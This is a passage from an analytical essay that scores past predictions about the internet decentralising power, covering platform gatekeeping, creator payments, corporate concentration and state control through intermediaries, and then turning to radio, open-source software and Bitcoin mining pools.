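Companies can still remove a work after it appears. YouTube deletes millions of videos every quarter, mostly after software flags them. A writer who wants to avoid a platform's rules can set up a website, but still needs a hosting company and a domain name. In January 2021, after a mob attacked the US Capitol, Apple and Google removed the social network Parler from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it, all within a few days. Parler was offline for about a month. Such cases are rare and mostly involve material that many companies find objectionable, but they show that hosting companies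 can act as gatekeepers.

#### Being found

Attention was already concentrated when the web was only a few years old. *The Nature of Markets in the World Wide Web* (Adamic and Huberman, 2000) examined the sites that about 60,000 AOL customers visited on one day in December 1997. The most popular 1% of those sites received more than half of the visits.

YouTube is harder to study because its search results favour popular videos. *Dialing for Videos* (McGrady and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by trying random video addresses until about 10,000 had worked. Half of the videos had fewer than about 40 views. Fewer than 4% had more than 10,000 views, but these accounted for about 94% of all views. Many people upload a video only for friends or a school class, so these figures don't show that nearly everyone who seeks an audience fails.

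Music is a better test, because most people who release a song commercially want listeners. Luminate, a company that tracks music sales, counted 184 million tracks on streaming services in 2023, and 86% of them had 1,000 plays or fewer that year. There were far fewer recordings in 1995, and a shop could stock only a small fraction of them. Most of today's obscure tracks would probably never have reached a shop, so their makers have gained listeners, even if only a few dozen.

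Concentrated attention alone doesn't prove that a company is acting as a gatekeeper, since people also choose what is already popular. But companies influence those choices when they rank search results and recommend videos. When Google or YouTube changes its ranking, a publisher can lose much of its audience even if the company doesn't refuse or remove any of the publisher's work.

Claim 10 scores 0.5 for both 2006 and 2026. It is true on the narrower reading that nobody has to approve a work in advance, but companies could already remove blogs and home pages in 2006 and still can. The claim is about having a chance to reach the public, not the size of the audience, so scoring it 0 because a work might not be found would be too strict.

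### Claim 11: Audiences pay creators directly

Adam Curry's "virtual record company" delivers music straight to the listener, and technically Spotify does the same, but the listener's money often passes through a record company before it reaches the performers. Of a $10 monthly subscription, Spotify pays roughly $7 to record companies, music publishers and other rights holders, including about $5.50 for the recordings. If the performers' contracts pay a 20% royalty, they share about $1.10 and their record companies keep the other $4.40. Musicians who own their recordings do better, but three companies (Universal, Sony and Warner) still account for around two-thirds of recorded music revenue.

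Creators do much better when their audience pays them directly. Substack, which lets writers charge for newsletters, takes 10%, and card processing takes a little more, so a writer keeps over $8 of a $10 subscription. Patreon, where fans pay artists and podcasters each month, also charges new creators 10%. A writer with 1,000 paying subscribers can earn a living this way, which very few musicians could do from 1,000 listeners on Spotify.

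However, these services handle only a small part of the money. Substack had about 5 million paid subscriptions in March 2025, while Spotify had 263 million paying subscribers and Netflix about 300 million at the end of 2024. Customers of OnlyFans, best known for pornography, spent $7.2 billion in its 2024 financial year, more than on any similar service. Recorded music brought in four times as much worldwide in 2024, and Netflix alone took in $39 billion.

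These services are also intermediaries. OnlyFans keeps 20% of what its customers pay. Patreon has had to deal with a larger intermediary, Apple, which told it in 2024 to use Apple's payment system for memberships bought in Patreon's iPhone app. Apple takes up to 30% of those payments, so a creator whose fans paid that way could lose more to Apple than to Patreon.

Some artists have managed without a platform or label, usually after one had made them famous. In 2007 the band Radiohead, whose contract with EMI had ended, sold an album from its own website and let fans choose the price. It then released the album on CD through conventional labels.

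In another passage preserved by Elon University, Gates also predicted that advertisers would divide some of the billions they spent on media and direct mail among people who agreed to watch their advertisements. Small schemes of this kind exist, but most online advertising money goes to Google, Meta, Amazon and other companies that sell access to an audience. YouTube pays viewers nothing, though it normally gives video makers 55% of the revenue from advertisements on their longer videos.

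Claim 11 scores 0 for both years. In 2006 most of the money still went through record companies, publishers, broadcasters and shops. By 2026 the share that reached creators without passing through a label, publisher or platform was still small. Even if Substack and Patreon count as direct payment, they account for far less than half of spending. A lenient scorer could give Curry 0.5 because record shops largely disappeared, but the criterion depends on who gets paid.

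### Claim 12: No company dominates the network

Whether one company dominates the internet depends on which layer we measure. The four layers that matter most here are carriage, which moves packets between places; hosting, which stores websites and runs the programs behind them; naming, which the domain name system handles; and applications, the part people see, such as search engines and messaging services.

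#### Carriage

Carriage of internet traffic was in one sense more centralised before the public came online. Until April 1995, the US government's National Science Foundation paid for the main American backbone, the long-distance lines that connected smaller networks. Private companies then took over, and more than 75,000 separate networks now exchange traffic.

Internet traffic has become concentrated in fewer networks. Labovitz and colleagues (2010), in *Internet Inter-Domain Traffic*, collected measurements from 110 network operators over two years. In 2007 half of the traffic came from thousands of networks, but by 2009 it came from only about 150. Sandvine, which sells traffic-management equipment, later estimated that six American companies (Google, Netflix, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon) accounted for 57% of traffic in 2021 and 48% in 2022. Part of that drop may be due to how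 Sandvine measured traffic. Video takes up far more capacity than text, so these figures are a better measure of who uses the network's capacity than of who controls the network.

The same companies have also moved into carrying internet traffic. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon used less than a tenth of the world's undersea cable capacity before 2012 and about two-thirds of it by 2022, increasingly on cables they own or helped pay for.

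#### Hosting

In 1995 many organisations ran websites on their own machines. Most now rent at least some of their computing from a cloud provider. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that in late 2025 Amazon received about 29% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, which together is more than 60%.

Content-delivery networks keep copies of websites on servers near their readers and protect the originals from attack. Cloudflare, the most widely used, serves about 20% of all websites, according to the survey company W3Techs, so one mistake there can have wide effects. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare cut off access to many services, including X and ChatGPT, for several hours. Amazon had a similar failure a month earlier. The network that Baran designed could route packets around a broken line, but that doesn't keep a website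 available when the only company that holds its data fails.

#### Naming

Internet naming has a single centre by design, because two people can't both own yahoo.com. ICANN coordinates the central list of names, and one American company, Verisign, runs the registry for .com, which holds more than 40% of the world's registered names. Verisign has limited freedom to use this position because its contracts cap its prices and it sells to hundreds of competing retailers.

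#### Applications

Applications are the most concentrated layer. Google handles about 90% of web searches worldwide, according to the web analytics company StatCounter, though that figure excludes questions people ask chatbots instead. In August 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 alone to be the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers, and its own browser, Chrome, accounts for about two-thirds of web browsing. More than 3 billion people use at least one of Meta's applications every day, even though China blocks them.

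#### Why open standards did not prevent this

The web and email both use published standards that anyone can adopt for free, and many early writers expected this openness to keep any company from taking over. In RFC 9518, *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023), Mark Nottingham, an engineer who has helped write several of those standards, examines why it didn't. Engineers publish internet standards as RFCs, but this one gives Nottingham's own view and is not a standard. He defines centralisation as a situation in which one entity or a small group can exclusively observe, control or profit from the use of an internet function.

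Email is the clearest example. Anyone can run a mail server, and the standard gives no server authority over the others. But spam made operators suspicious of mail from unfamiliar servers, and filtering spam well takes staff and a lot of data. Most people therefore use one of a few large providers. In practice, these providers decide whose mail arrives, and they may reject messages from small servers.

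Companies can also build closed services on open standards. Facebook sends its pages to browsers using the same standards as every other website, but those standards don't cover its list of who is friends with whom, which is what keeps people there. Standards bodies could write a standard for such lists, but adoption is voluntary, so they can't make Facebook use it. Nottingham also warns that decentralising one function can lead to centralisation elsewhere. He still thinks standards can help, for example by making it easier to switch providers or using encryption to limit what intermediaries can see. But he expects governments will often have to act too, for instance through competition law.

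#### The verdict

Claim 12 scores 0.5 for both years. Coover's prediction of many vendors failed, because one company has had more than half of worldwide use in an important application for most of the web's history. In 2006, Microsoft's Internet Explorer had over 80% of browser use. Andreessen's own company, Netscape, had led that market until Microsoft began giving its browser away with Windows. The claim gets half credit because Andreessen's literal prediction, that no single company would control everything, remains true. A scorer who thinks that prediction is too weak to deserve credit would give 0.

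A related prediction shows how much the scoring date can matter. Elon University's *The Five Worst Predictions of the Internet Age* includes the statement that all proprietary online services were "on a march to extinction". It looked foolish around 2000, when AOL had more than 20 million subscribers, but less so after CompuServe closed its original service in 2009 and AOL ended its dial-up service in September 2025. However, Apple now decides which programs can appear in the App Store on more than a billion iPhones, a larger audience than AOL or CompuServe ever had.

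## Why the claims failed or held, and who expected it

In the spring of 1996, soon after Barlow published his Declaration, two science-fiction writers told a conference that the internet would become a means of control. Vernor Vinge described a network that would send data to the government and take commands from it. Tom Maddox thought businesses would help build such a network, because they also benefit when people are accountable. Lessig (2006) recounts both talks in *Code Version 2.0* and says the audience found it very hard to imagine anyone controlling the internet this way. Over the next ten years, Lessig and three other legal scholars at American universities made similar forecasts that were specific enough to score.

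### Boyle, Goldsmith, Lessig and Wu

Boyle thought internet enthusiasts had too simple an idea of law. They pictured a ruler giving orders to the people in a territory and punishing anyone who disobeyed. That would work badly online, but a government could also make companies enforce its rules or have the rules built into equipment. In 1995 the Clinton administration proposed making internet providers strictly liable for their subscribers' copyright infringement, even if they knew nothing about the copying. Boyle expected such a rule to turn providers into private police, who would monitor their customers without the constitutional limits that bind the government. Laws on equipment already existed. A 1992 law, for example, required manufacturers to build digital tape recorders that could copy a recording but not the copy.

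In *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998), Goldsmith replied to writers such as Johnson and Post. He pointed out that Tobago could pass a law to bind the whole world, but could enforce it only against people within its reach, mainly those who live or keep assets there. Most people who publish online therefore have little to fear from most foreign laws. But a government can still make foreign material harder to get by acting against the local companies that carry it and the local people who use it.

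Goldsmith's main example was CompuServe, which had an office, staff and servers in Germany. In December 1995 Bavarian officials threatened to prosecute it for carrying pornographic discussion groups. CompuServe couldn't block the groups in Germany alone, so it blocked them for its customers everywhere. Sceptics often cited this case to show that one country's law could affect users in all the others. Goldsmith added that CompuServe then began looking for a way to filter by country, and he expected such filters to become cheap. He thought courts could handle the remaining conflicts with the rules they already used for international telephone calls, mail and newspapers.

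In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), Lessig argued that software regulates people much as law does, because it determines what they can do. In an essay for Harvard Magazine, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, he called it dangerous to rely on freedom that came from the internet's design, which people could change. The original design did not reveal who was sending a message, but companies wanted to know whom they were dealing with. He expected them to add systems that could certify, for instance, that a user was over 18 or American, and governments could then use these systems too. Nobody would have to force people to carry a digital identity card. In a passage quoted in a review from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, Lessig wrote that "the key is incentives", because most people would accept a card if life online was awkward without one.

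He made two other forecasts that can be scored. The first was that copy protection would give copyright owners more control than the law did. *What Larry Doesn't Get* (Post, 2000), a critical review of the book, quotes his examples: software could determine whether someone read a work once or a hundred times, pasted a passage from it or sent it to a friend. The second was that what people could reach online would depend on their location.

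In January 2006, shortly before publishing a book with Goldsmith on who controls the internet, Tim Wu of Columbia University told a Boston Globe columnist that "the story of the next 10 years will be one of rising government power". This forecast, which Shea reports in *Sovereignty in cyberspace*, is one of the few from any side with a deadline.

Louis Pouzin's 1976 warning of a struggle between telephone carriers and the computer industry was about companies as much as governments. Two network designs were then competing. In one, the core of the network keeps track of every connection, which gives its operator more control. In the other, which Pouzin favoured and the internet adopted, the core does little more than pass packets along. Clark and colleagues note that people often blame the hostility of the French telephone authority for the failure of Pouzin's own network. He was right that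 the choice of design was also a choice about power, but neither the carriers nor IBM, then the largest computer company, came to dominate the internet. The table leaves him out because he offered several possible outcomes rather than one forecast.

| | Claim | Source | Held if, on the scoring date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | States will act through private companies | Boyle, 1997 | Most large economies make providers, platforms or payment companies enforce rules on their users |
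| 14 | Existing rules on jurisdiction will cope | Goldsmith, 1998 | Courts settle most cross-border online disputes with the rules they use offline, and large economies need no special ones |
| 15 | Commerce will build identity checks that states then use | Lessig, 1999 | Companies can identify most users, and governments routinely use this to enforce the law |
| 16 | Copy protection will give owners more than the law does | Lessig, 1999 | Software stops most users from doing things with a work that copyright law allows, such as lending it |
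| 17 | Access will vary by location | Lessig, 1999 | Most leading services change what people can reach according to their country, including on governments' orders |
| 18 | Government power will grow over the next decade | Wu, 2006 | By 2016 governments control more of what most users can read and do online than in 2006 |

Claims of this kind are easier to satisfy than the earlier twelve. A writer who predicts that states will do something can cite any state that has done it, but a prediction that they cannot is wrong as soon as an important state does. The criteria are meant to correct for this by referring to most large economies, services or users.

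In 2006 Lessig admitted that he was not sure what time horizon he had intended for his forecasts, and wrote that some had not come true "yet". He also meant them as warnings, and later credited campaigners with preventing the worst. Either defence could excuse almost any failure, so his claims are scored on the same two dates as the others.

### The 2009 dispute over Lessig

Ten years after the book appeared, critics could argue that Lessig had been wrong. Cato Unbound (2009), an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, invited him to debate three other writers. One of them, the policy analyst Adam Thierer, noted that Lessig had worried a great deal about AOL, a "walled garden" whose owner decided what its members could do. AOL had since opened up to keep its customers, and its parent company was getting rid of it. Thierer declared walled gardens dead. He added that piracy was rampant,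 copy protection had failed and most people online were still anonymous. The journalist Declan McCullagh pointed out that Passport, Microsoft's attempt at a single login for many websites, had also failed.

Lessig conceded that digital certificates, the form of identification he had expected, were still rare. But he listed three tools that companies had built since 1995 for their own purposes: equipment that inspects the contents of packets, cheap ways to find a user's location, and cookies that track people between websites. A French court had already relied on finding users' locations in the Yahoo case. He thought these tools were enough to make the internet far easier to regulate, at least for the great majority who don't try to evade controls.

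The other participant, Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard, was more worried about new products than about AOL. Apple and Amazon decided which programs could run on the iPhone and the Kindle, and he expected governments to make demands of the companies once enough people depended on these devices. Thierer replied that nobody had forced Zittrain to buy an iPhone, and took the App Store's billion downloads in its first nine months as a sign of healthy competition.

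By the criteria in the table, Thierer was right about copy protection and half right about identity. Claim 16 scores 0 for 2006, when CDs had no effective protection and most downloaded music was unlicensed. It would also have scored 0 for 2009, when Apple removed copy protection from the music it sold. Claim 15 scores 0.5 for 2006 because most websites accepted any name a user typed, but companies could identify some users when a government asked. Shea's column mentions a Chinese journalist who was serving ten years in prison after Yahoo helped the authorities trace him.

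Thierer's claim is harder to defend if he meant that governments had gained nothing. Zittrain described how Thailand blocked all of YouTube over videos that mocked its king, then unblocked it after YouTube agreed to hide such videos from Thai visitors. Claim 17 gets 0.5 for 2006 because Yahoo and Google already adjusted what people saw in some countries, but most services did not.

### The same claims in 2026

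The App Store that Thierer praised became the largest walled garden so far. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of American immigration officers, after the Justice Department asked it to. Thierer had objected that comparing Apple to Big Brother confused private persuasion with public power. Here a government used Apple's control of its store, much as Zittrain had expected.

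Identity checks also spread, though not in the form Lessig imagined. Most people now use the internet through a phone contract, an app store account and a few logins that companies can connect to a name or a payment card. Governments send Google alone hundreds of thousands of requests for user data a year. Since July 2025 Britain has required pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, and private firms do most of the checking with face scans, bank cards or identity documents. Claim 15 therefore scores 1 for 2026. A stricter scorer could give 0.5, because governments rather than companies are introducing some of the newest systems. China introduced a national online identity in 2025, and European Union governments must offer citizens digital identity wallets by the end of 2026.

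Copy protection recovered too, once people began to rent access instead of buying copies. A Netflix or Spotify subscriber can't lend or resell a film or song and loses access when the payments stop. Even buyers can lose access, as in July 2009, when Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindles because the company that had sold them did not own the rights. But music downloads remain unprotected, and people still visit piracy sites billions of times a year for unrestricted copies. Claim 16 gets 0.5 for 2026 because it is true of licensed services but false for many users.

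Claim 17 scores 1 for 2026. Streaming services offer different catalogues in different countries, and when a government declares a post illegal, the largest platforms routinely hide it only in that country.

Boyle's claim scores 1 for both years. Strict liability for internet providers never became law in the United States, but a 1998 act protects hosting companies from copyright liability only if they remove infringing copies when owners complain. The European Union adopted a similar rule for illegal material in 2000, and China made its companies police their users. Boyle's predictions about particular technologies were less accurate. He worried that governments would use PICS, a system for labelling web pages so that software could filter them, but few websites ever labelled their pages and China built its filter without the labels. He also thought that government purchases might make the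 Clipper chip an industry standard, but they didn't.

Goldsmith's claim gets 0.5 for both years. Courts settle most international disputes about online activity with ordinary rules. His point about how far a country can enforce its laws has also held up well. In October 2025 Britain's communications regulator fined 4chan, an American message board with no office in Britain, and 4chan refused to pay. But large economies have had to write special rules. In 2000 the European Union made most online services answer mainly to the law of the member state where they were based. Between 2013 and 2018 Microsoft fought an American warrant for emails it stored in Ireland, and the courts had not settled the matter when Congress changed the law. A lenient scorer could give Goldsmith 1, since he allowed that regulation would change and that countries would sign new treaties.

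Wu's forecast came true by its 2016 deadline, so it scores 1. China blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009, and by 2016 it had several times as many internet users as when Wu spoke. Russia began a national list of banned websites in 2012, and Freedom House's scores began a long run of declines in 2011. The main exception was the spread of encryption.

### How control became possible

These writers' arguments fit together into an explanation with four steps.

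1. Users depend on intermediaries.
2. Intermediaries have staff and assets within reach of a state.
3. A rule can work if it binds most people.
4. Economies of scale leave a few large intermediaries.

Cheap communication created a need for new intermediaries, although it was supposed to remove them. As Goldsmith observed, information isn't much use unless people can organise it, select from it and block what they don't want. When publishing and sending messages became easier, people had more need for search engines, spam filters and ways to judge a stranger's honesty. Few people can do this work themselves, so they needed others to do it.

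The second step makes intermediaries useful to governments. Lessig noted that when volunteers and university researchers wrote most of the internet's software, a government had little power over them. But export controls on encryption held back the products that ordinary people used, because Netscape and IBM were not going to break American law. Programmers had called the controls pointless because code could cross any border, and they could get the code themselves. Threatening a company's staff can work even faster. In September 2021, Apple and Google removed an app that told Russians how to vote tactically against the ruling party, after Russian officials threatened to prosecute the companies' local employees.

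The third step is that a control can work even if someone can always get around it. A burglar can pick a lock, but locks still prevent most burglaries. Lessig compared internet users to cows, which could push through a wire fence but rarely do. The Beijing students who had free, uncensored access but didn't use it are good evidence for this comparison.

The fourth step was the most controversial at the time. Lessig wrote that as software became commercial, it would come from "a smaller number of large companies". Post questioned this because new websites were appearing so quickly. He argued that competition would protect users, just as bookshops let people browse because customers would otherwise go elsewhere. He was right about variety, since there are far more websites now than in 2000, but most people's time and money go to a few of them.

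Costs partly explain why users became concentrated in a few large companies. If a good spam filter costs $50 million a year to run, however many people use it, a company with one million users spends $50 per user, while a company with a billion spends 5 cents. Large services also attract people because other people are already there. This concentration makes state control much easier, although a government can also give orders to hundreds of small internet providers, as China did. It also allows a single company's decision to affect a large part of the world.

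### What escaped control

Encryption is the only subject on which a decentralising claim held in full. An encryption program does its work on the user's own device. Once someone has a copy, no company has to keep providing a service for it to go on working, so a government can't turn it off by giving an order to a supplier. Parts of the failed claims that did come true often share this feature. A pirated song still plays after the website that supplied it has closed. The Tornado Cash programs kept running after the US Treasury sanctioned them, because nobody had to operate them. (An AI model that someone has downloaded can also keep working in this way, if its owner has the hardware to run it.)

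In the same review, Post compared the internet's software to the English language, which embodies important values and changes without any plan or ministry. He used the comparison to argue that governments should leave software to individual choice. But English, like the encryption program, doesn't need a company to keep it running, whereas Facebook and most other online services work only while a company runs them.

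This feature explains why governments could not take encryption away. The widespread use of encryption depended instead on large companies switching it on by default, and companies can also switch some of it off, as Apple did in Britain.

### Testing the explanation

The table compares the explanation with all eighteen verdicts.

| | Claim | 2006 | 2026 | How well the explanation fits the 2026 verdict |
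|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | States cannot block content and stay in world trade | 0.5 | 0 | Well: gateways and local companies do the blocking |
| 2 | The network routes ordinary users around censorship | 0 | 0 | Well: most people use what they can easily reach |
| 3 | States cannot keep strong encryption from the public | 1 | 1 | Well: the software works without a supplier |
| 4 | Copyright becomes unenforceable | 0.5 | 0 | Badly: copied files also work without a supplier |
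| 5 | States cannot apply territorial law | 0 | 0 | Well: addresses from internet providers reveal users' countries |
| 6 | States lose tax and financial regulation | 0.5 | 0 | Well: marketplaces and banks collect and report |
| 7 | Distance stops mattering | 0.5 | 0.5 | Badly: distance doesn't depend on a control point |
| 8 | Online communities make their own law and states defer | 0.5 | 0.5 | Badly: states could overrule platforms far more often |
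| 9 | Middlemen in commerce disappear | 0 | 0 | Not a test |
| 10 | Anyone can publish without a gatekeeper's consent | 0.5 | 0.5 | Partly: it accounts for removals, but not for the end of approval in advance |
| 11 | Audiences pay creators directly | 0 | 0 | Not a test |
| 12 | No company dominates the network | 0.5 | 0.5 | Not a test |
| 13 | States will act through private companies | 1 | 1 | Not a test |
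| 14 | Existing rules on jurisdiction will cope | 0.5 | 0.5 | Badly: the claim is about which law applies |
| 15 | Commerce will build identity checks that states then use | 0.5 | 1 | Not a test |
| 16 | Copy protection will give owners more than the law does | 0 | 0.5 | Well: it works on streaming services but not on copied files |
| 17 | Access will vary by location | 0.5 | 1 | Well, for the same reason as claim 5 |
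| 18 | Government power will grow over the next decade | – | 1 | Well: governments had more people and larger companies to act on |

Five verdicts can't count as support for the explanation because they are already part of it. Claims 9, 11 and 12 are about whether people depend on intermediaries and how large those intermediaries are. Claims 13 and 15 say that states will make use of companies, which restates the explanation's second step. Of the remaining thirteen verdicts, the explanation fits eight well, one partly and four badly. The eight are not all independent, since claims 5 and 17 are nearly mirror images.

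Copyright is the most damaging of the cases that fit the explanation poorly. A copied song needs no continuing service, so copyright should have been as hard to enforce as a ban on encryption. It was easier to enforce because most people preferred an easy, licensed service and search engines made pirated copies harder to find. The explanation therefore needs another condition. A technology that works without a supplier is beyond control for most people only if they can also get it without much effort. Encryption met this condition because companies installed it by default, but no large company had a reason to do the same for piracy.

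The other three claims show narrower limits of the explanation. Distance matters because goods are heavy and friends tend to live nearby, which has little to do with companies or governments. Goldsmith's claim was about legal doctrine, and a state can have plenty of power over a company while its courts still disagree about whose law applies. The verdict on online communities' own law shows that the explanation covers what governments can do, not what they choose to do. Courts could hear many more complaints about deleted posts or late eBay parcels, but governments mostly leave these disputes to the platforms because they are small and numerous.

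#### Post's reply to Goldsmith

Post, Johnson's co-author, also based an objection on the number of disputes. Goldsmith had called online activity "functionally identical" to international dealings by mail or telephone. *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"* (Post, 2002) accepts that a single online sale to Singapore raises the same legal questions as a sale by mail, but argues that a rule can work well for rare cases and break down when nearly every case is of that kind. In 1450 almost everything that affected Singapore happened nearby. By 1950 more of it happened abroad, though a map of those events would still have shown roughly where Singapore was. A map of the online events that affect Singapore would show points scattered all over the world. Post argued that if every country may regulate whatever affects it, every website has to obey the laws of every country.

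Post's best evidence was a 1995 copyright case. Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister, posted works by the church's founder to a Usenet discussion group, and computers at the internet provider Netcom copied them automatically. American law at the time made anyone who copied a protected work liable, whatever they knew or intended, and under an earlier appeals court ruling, temporary copies on a computer counted. But thousands of other Usenet computers had done the same thing as Netcom's. The judge thought it made no sense to hold them all liable, so he changed the rule and decided that Netcom had not directly infringed the copyright.

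Post was right that scale can change the nature of a legal problem, but what happened next supports the control-point explanation. Congress gave companies like Netcom similar protection in the 1998 copyright act, but companies that host other people's material keep that protection only if they remove copies when owners complain. There were too many infringements for courts to handle one by one, so the law gave much of the work to intermediaries, which could automate it. Something similar happened with conflicting national laws. Small websites ignore most foreign rules because nobody can enforce those rules against them, while the largest platforms employ lawyers and use location data to follow dozens of countries' laws. This doesn't answer Post's objection that people shouldn't have to obey governments they never consented to, but that objection is a moral claim rather than a forecast.

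#### An explanation built after the fact

Anyone who already knows the eighteen outcomes can probably find an explanation that fits most of them. The best defence of this explanation is that parts of it were published early. Boyle described enforcement through companies in 1997, and Goldsmith published the second and third steps in 1998, two years before the Yahoo judgment and five before China's Great Firewall began operating. Goldsmith's article was also known before events supported it. Post counted nearly a hundred citations to it by March 2002, when he was trying to refute it.

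But this explanation includes only the parts of these writers' arguments that worked, and leaves out others such as Boyle's content labels and Lessig's digital certificates. Lessig also came to believe that his theory didn't explain what would motivate governments to act. In 2006 he borrowed Zittrain's argument that a devastating computer attack would give them the political will to remake the internet, as the attacks of September 2001 had led to new surveillance laws. The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate, but governments did not remake the internet in response. They extended their control over it mostly through separate laws on copyright, tax, terrorism and children's safety.

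The idea that technologies escape control when they work without a supplier is more vulnerable to this objection, because it comes mainly from one success among twelve claims. The condition about effort is weaker still, because so far it only explains copyright. Both need testing on technologies that weren't used to develop them.

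## Other technologies that were expected to decentralise power

The claims so far all concern one technology, the internet. People had similar hopes for earlier and later inventions, so including these can widen the reference class. They can also test the idea that a technology escapes control if it is easy to get and works without a supplier.

A technology qualifies for this list if, at least ten years ago, a prominent writer or public figure of the time predicted in print that it would move control from central institutions to individuals. The ten below are not a complete list. The internet and encryption also qualify, but are left out because the earlier claims cover them.

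The scoring date is fifty years after the prediction or 2026, whichever is earlier, because sixteenth-century predictions were not about the twenty-first century. Access scores 1 if an ordinary person could use the technology without unusual money or skill, and 0.5 if only some people could, or only for some purposes. Control scores 1 if most people could do what the predictor had in mind, such as publish or make payments, without a government or company being able to stop them, monitor them or set their terms. It scores 0.5 if that was true only in some countries or for a sizeable minority, and 0 otherwise.

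### Radio

*Age of Broadcasting Radio* (1997) describes thousands of American amateurs talking to each other by radio before the First World War. The government banned amateur radio during the war and put the Navy in charge, then lifted the ban afterwards. By 1922 the United States had 576 licensed broadcasters, according to Elon University's *1890s – 1930s*, and the new magazine *Radio Broadcast* predicted that government would become "a living thing to its citizens". Others expected a "national town meeting" on the air, as American RadioWorks recounts. These predictions are vaguer than Barlow's, but they share his hope that ordinary people would gain a say.

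Anyone with some skill could build a radio transmitter, but two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so somebody has to decide who may use it. In 1926 a court ruled that the US government had no power to assign frequencies. About 200 new stations went on the air within months, and interference spoiled reception. Congress created the Federal Radio Commission in 1927, and in 1928 the commission gave most of the best frequencies to large commercial stations. Colleges and other non-commercial broadcasters ran about two-fifths of all stations in 1925, but by 1934 they had only about 2% of the airtime.

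Networks further concentrated control of radio. They sent one programme by telephone line to stations across the country, spreading the cost of a famous performer over a huge audience. Three equipment makers owned the first network, NBC, which was founded in 1926. RCA held half the shares, General Electric 30% and Westinghouse 20%, according to American Heritage. CBS followed a year later. In Germany the state took over instead. Eugen Hadamovsky, who ran broadcasting for the Nazis, called for the "unified use" of radio, the press and every other public medium, in a text translated by the German Propaganda Archive.

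In a 1932 essay excerpted by the Goethe-Institut, the German playwright Bertolt Brecht complained that radio only distributed programmes when it could also have let listeners speak. He was recommending a change, so his essay can't be scored as a forecast. The best forecast came from the science journalist Waldemar Kaempffert, who, according to Time, expected in 1924 that radio and other new media would produce a uniform national culture.

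Nearly 80% of Americans owned a radio by 1939, but they could only listen to it, so access scores 0.5. Control scores 0 because in 1972 American stations still needed a government licence and the BBC still had a legal monopoly on radio in Britain.

### Open-source software

Most companies that sell software keep the source code, the text that programmers write, to themselves, so customers can't see how a program works or change it. In his 1985 *GNU Manifesto*, the programmer Richard Stallman announced a free operating system and predicted that its users would "no longer be at the mercy of one programmer or company". If they wanted a change, they could make it themselves or hire anyone to do it.

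Stallman made this legally enforceable with a licence that lets anyone copy, change and share a program, as long as anyone who distributes a changed version also shares its source code. Linus Torvalds adopted the licence for Linux, the core of an operating system, which he began in 1991. Linux now runs most web servers, all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and, as part of Android, about 70% of smartphones, so access scores 1.

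An open-source licence also limits what the software's owner can do. In March 2024 the company behind Redis, a widely used database program, switched to a more restrictive licence. Within about a week, some of its developers launched a rival, Valkey, from the last open-source version, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Redis offered an open-source licence again in 2025. In October 2024 the Linux project removed about a dozen Russians from its list of maintainers because of sanctions, but they could still copy, change and run Linux.

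Most people, however, use open-source software that a company runs or packages for them. In May 2019 the United States restricted exports to Huawei, then the world's second-largest phone maker. Huawei could keep using Android's open code, but Google had to stop supplying its own app store, maps and other services for new models. Few customers outside China wanted an Android phone without those services, and Huawei's foreign sales collapsed.

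Stallman's prediction therefore scores 0.5 on control. He was right about organisations and enthusiasts who run the software themselves, but a person with an ordinary Android phone depends on Google about as much as an iPhone owner depends on Apple. Someone who reads the prediction as being only about those organisations and enthusiasts could give it 1.

### Bitcoin

In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, Timothy May (1992) predicted that encryption would let people trade over untraceable connections without learning each other's legal names. He had first handed out the manifesto at a cryptography conference in 1988. He thought such trade would "alter completely" the state's ability to tax and control economic dealings, and he expected the next ten years of progress in computing to make the change "essentially unstoppable".

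The plan required digital cash. A digital coin is easy to copy, so the system has to prevent its owner from spending it twice. In the 1980s the cryptographer David Chaum designed a system in which a bank checked each coin without learning who had spent it. His company, DigiCash, needed banks to adopt the system, but few did, and the company went bankrupt in 1998.

Bitcoin, which someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto proposed in 2008, replaced the bank with a public ledger that thousands of computers copy. About every ten minutes, one participant adds a block of new transactions and receives new bitcoins and fees. Participants compete for this right through mining, in which their computers guess numbers until one finds a number that passes a mathematical test. Rewriting the ledger reliably would take more guessing power than all the other miners have combined.

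#### Mining pools

A miner with 48 machines that each make 200 trillion guesses a second would have about one hundred-thousandth of the network's power in October 2026, and would win a block once every 690 days on average. Few businesses can wait two years for income, so miners join pools, which combine their guesses and divide the winnings. This gives members what Fortune (2026) calls a predictable cash flow.

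The operator of a Bitcoin mining pool usually chooses which transactions go into the block, which makes the pool a possible control point. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025), by the Bitcoin developer b10c, found that the six largest pools had less than 65% of the mining power in May 2017. By April 2025, six pools were mining more than 95% of blocks. The 2025 figure is partly an inference. It counts several small pools as part of AntPool, one of the two largest, because they were sending their members nearly the same blocks as AntPool.

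Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* gives the most recent figures. In early October 2026, Foundry had 26.6% of blocks, AntPool 21.0% and F2Pool 16.4%, and the six largest pools together had 85%. If the small pools that b10c suspected in 2025 of working for AntPool were still doing so, AntPool's share would be about 32% and the top six would again have 95%.

The pools have less power than these shares suggest. If Foundry refused to include a payment, another pool would probably include it soon afterwards, and the average wait would rise from 10 minutes to about 14. If pools with 95% of the mining power refused, the payment would still go through in a little over three hours on average. To keep it out for good, pools with more than half the power would have to reject every block that contained it. Miners can also switch pools within minutes. In 2021 the American company Marathon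 began leaving out transactions linked to sanctioned people, but stopped within a month after other Bitcoin users objected.

The network faced a more severe test the same year, when China, where more than half of all mining had taken place, banned it. The network's computing power fell by about half but recovered by the end of the year as miners moved abroad. Foundry, an American company, became the largest pool.

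#### Exchanges

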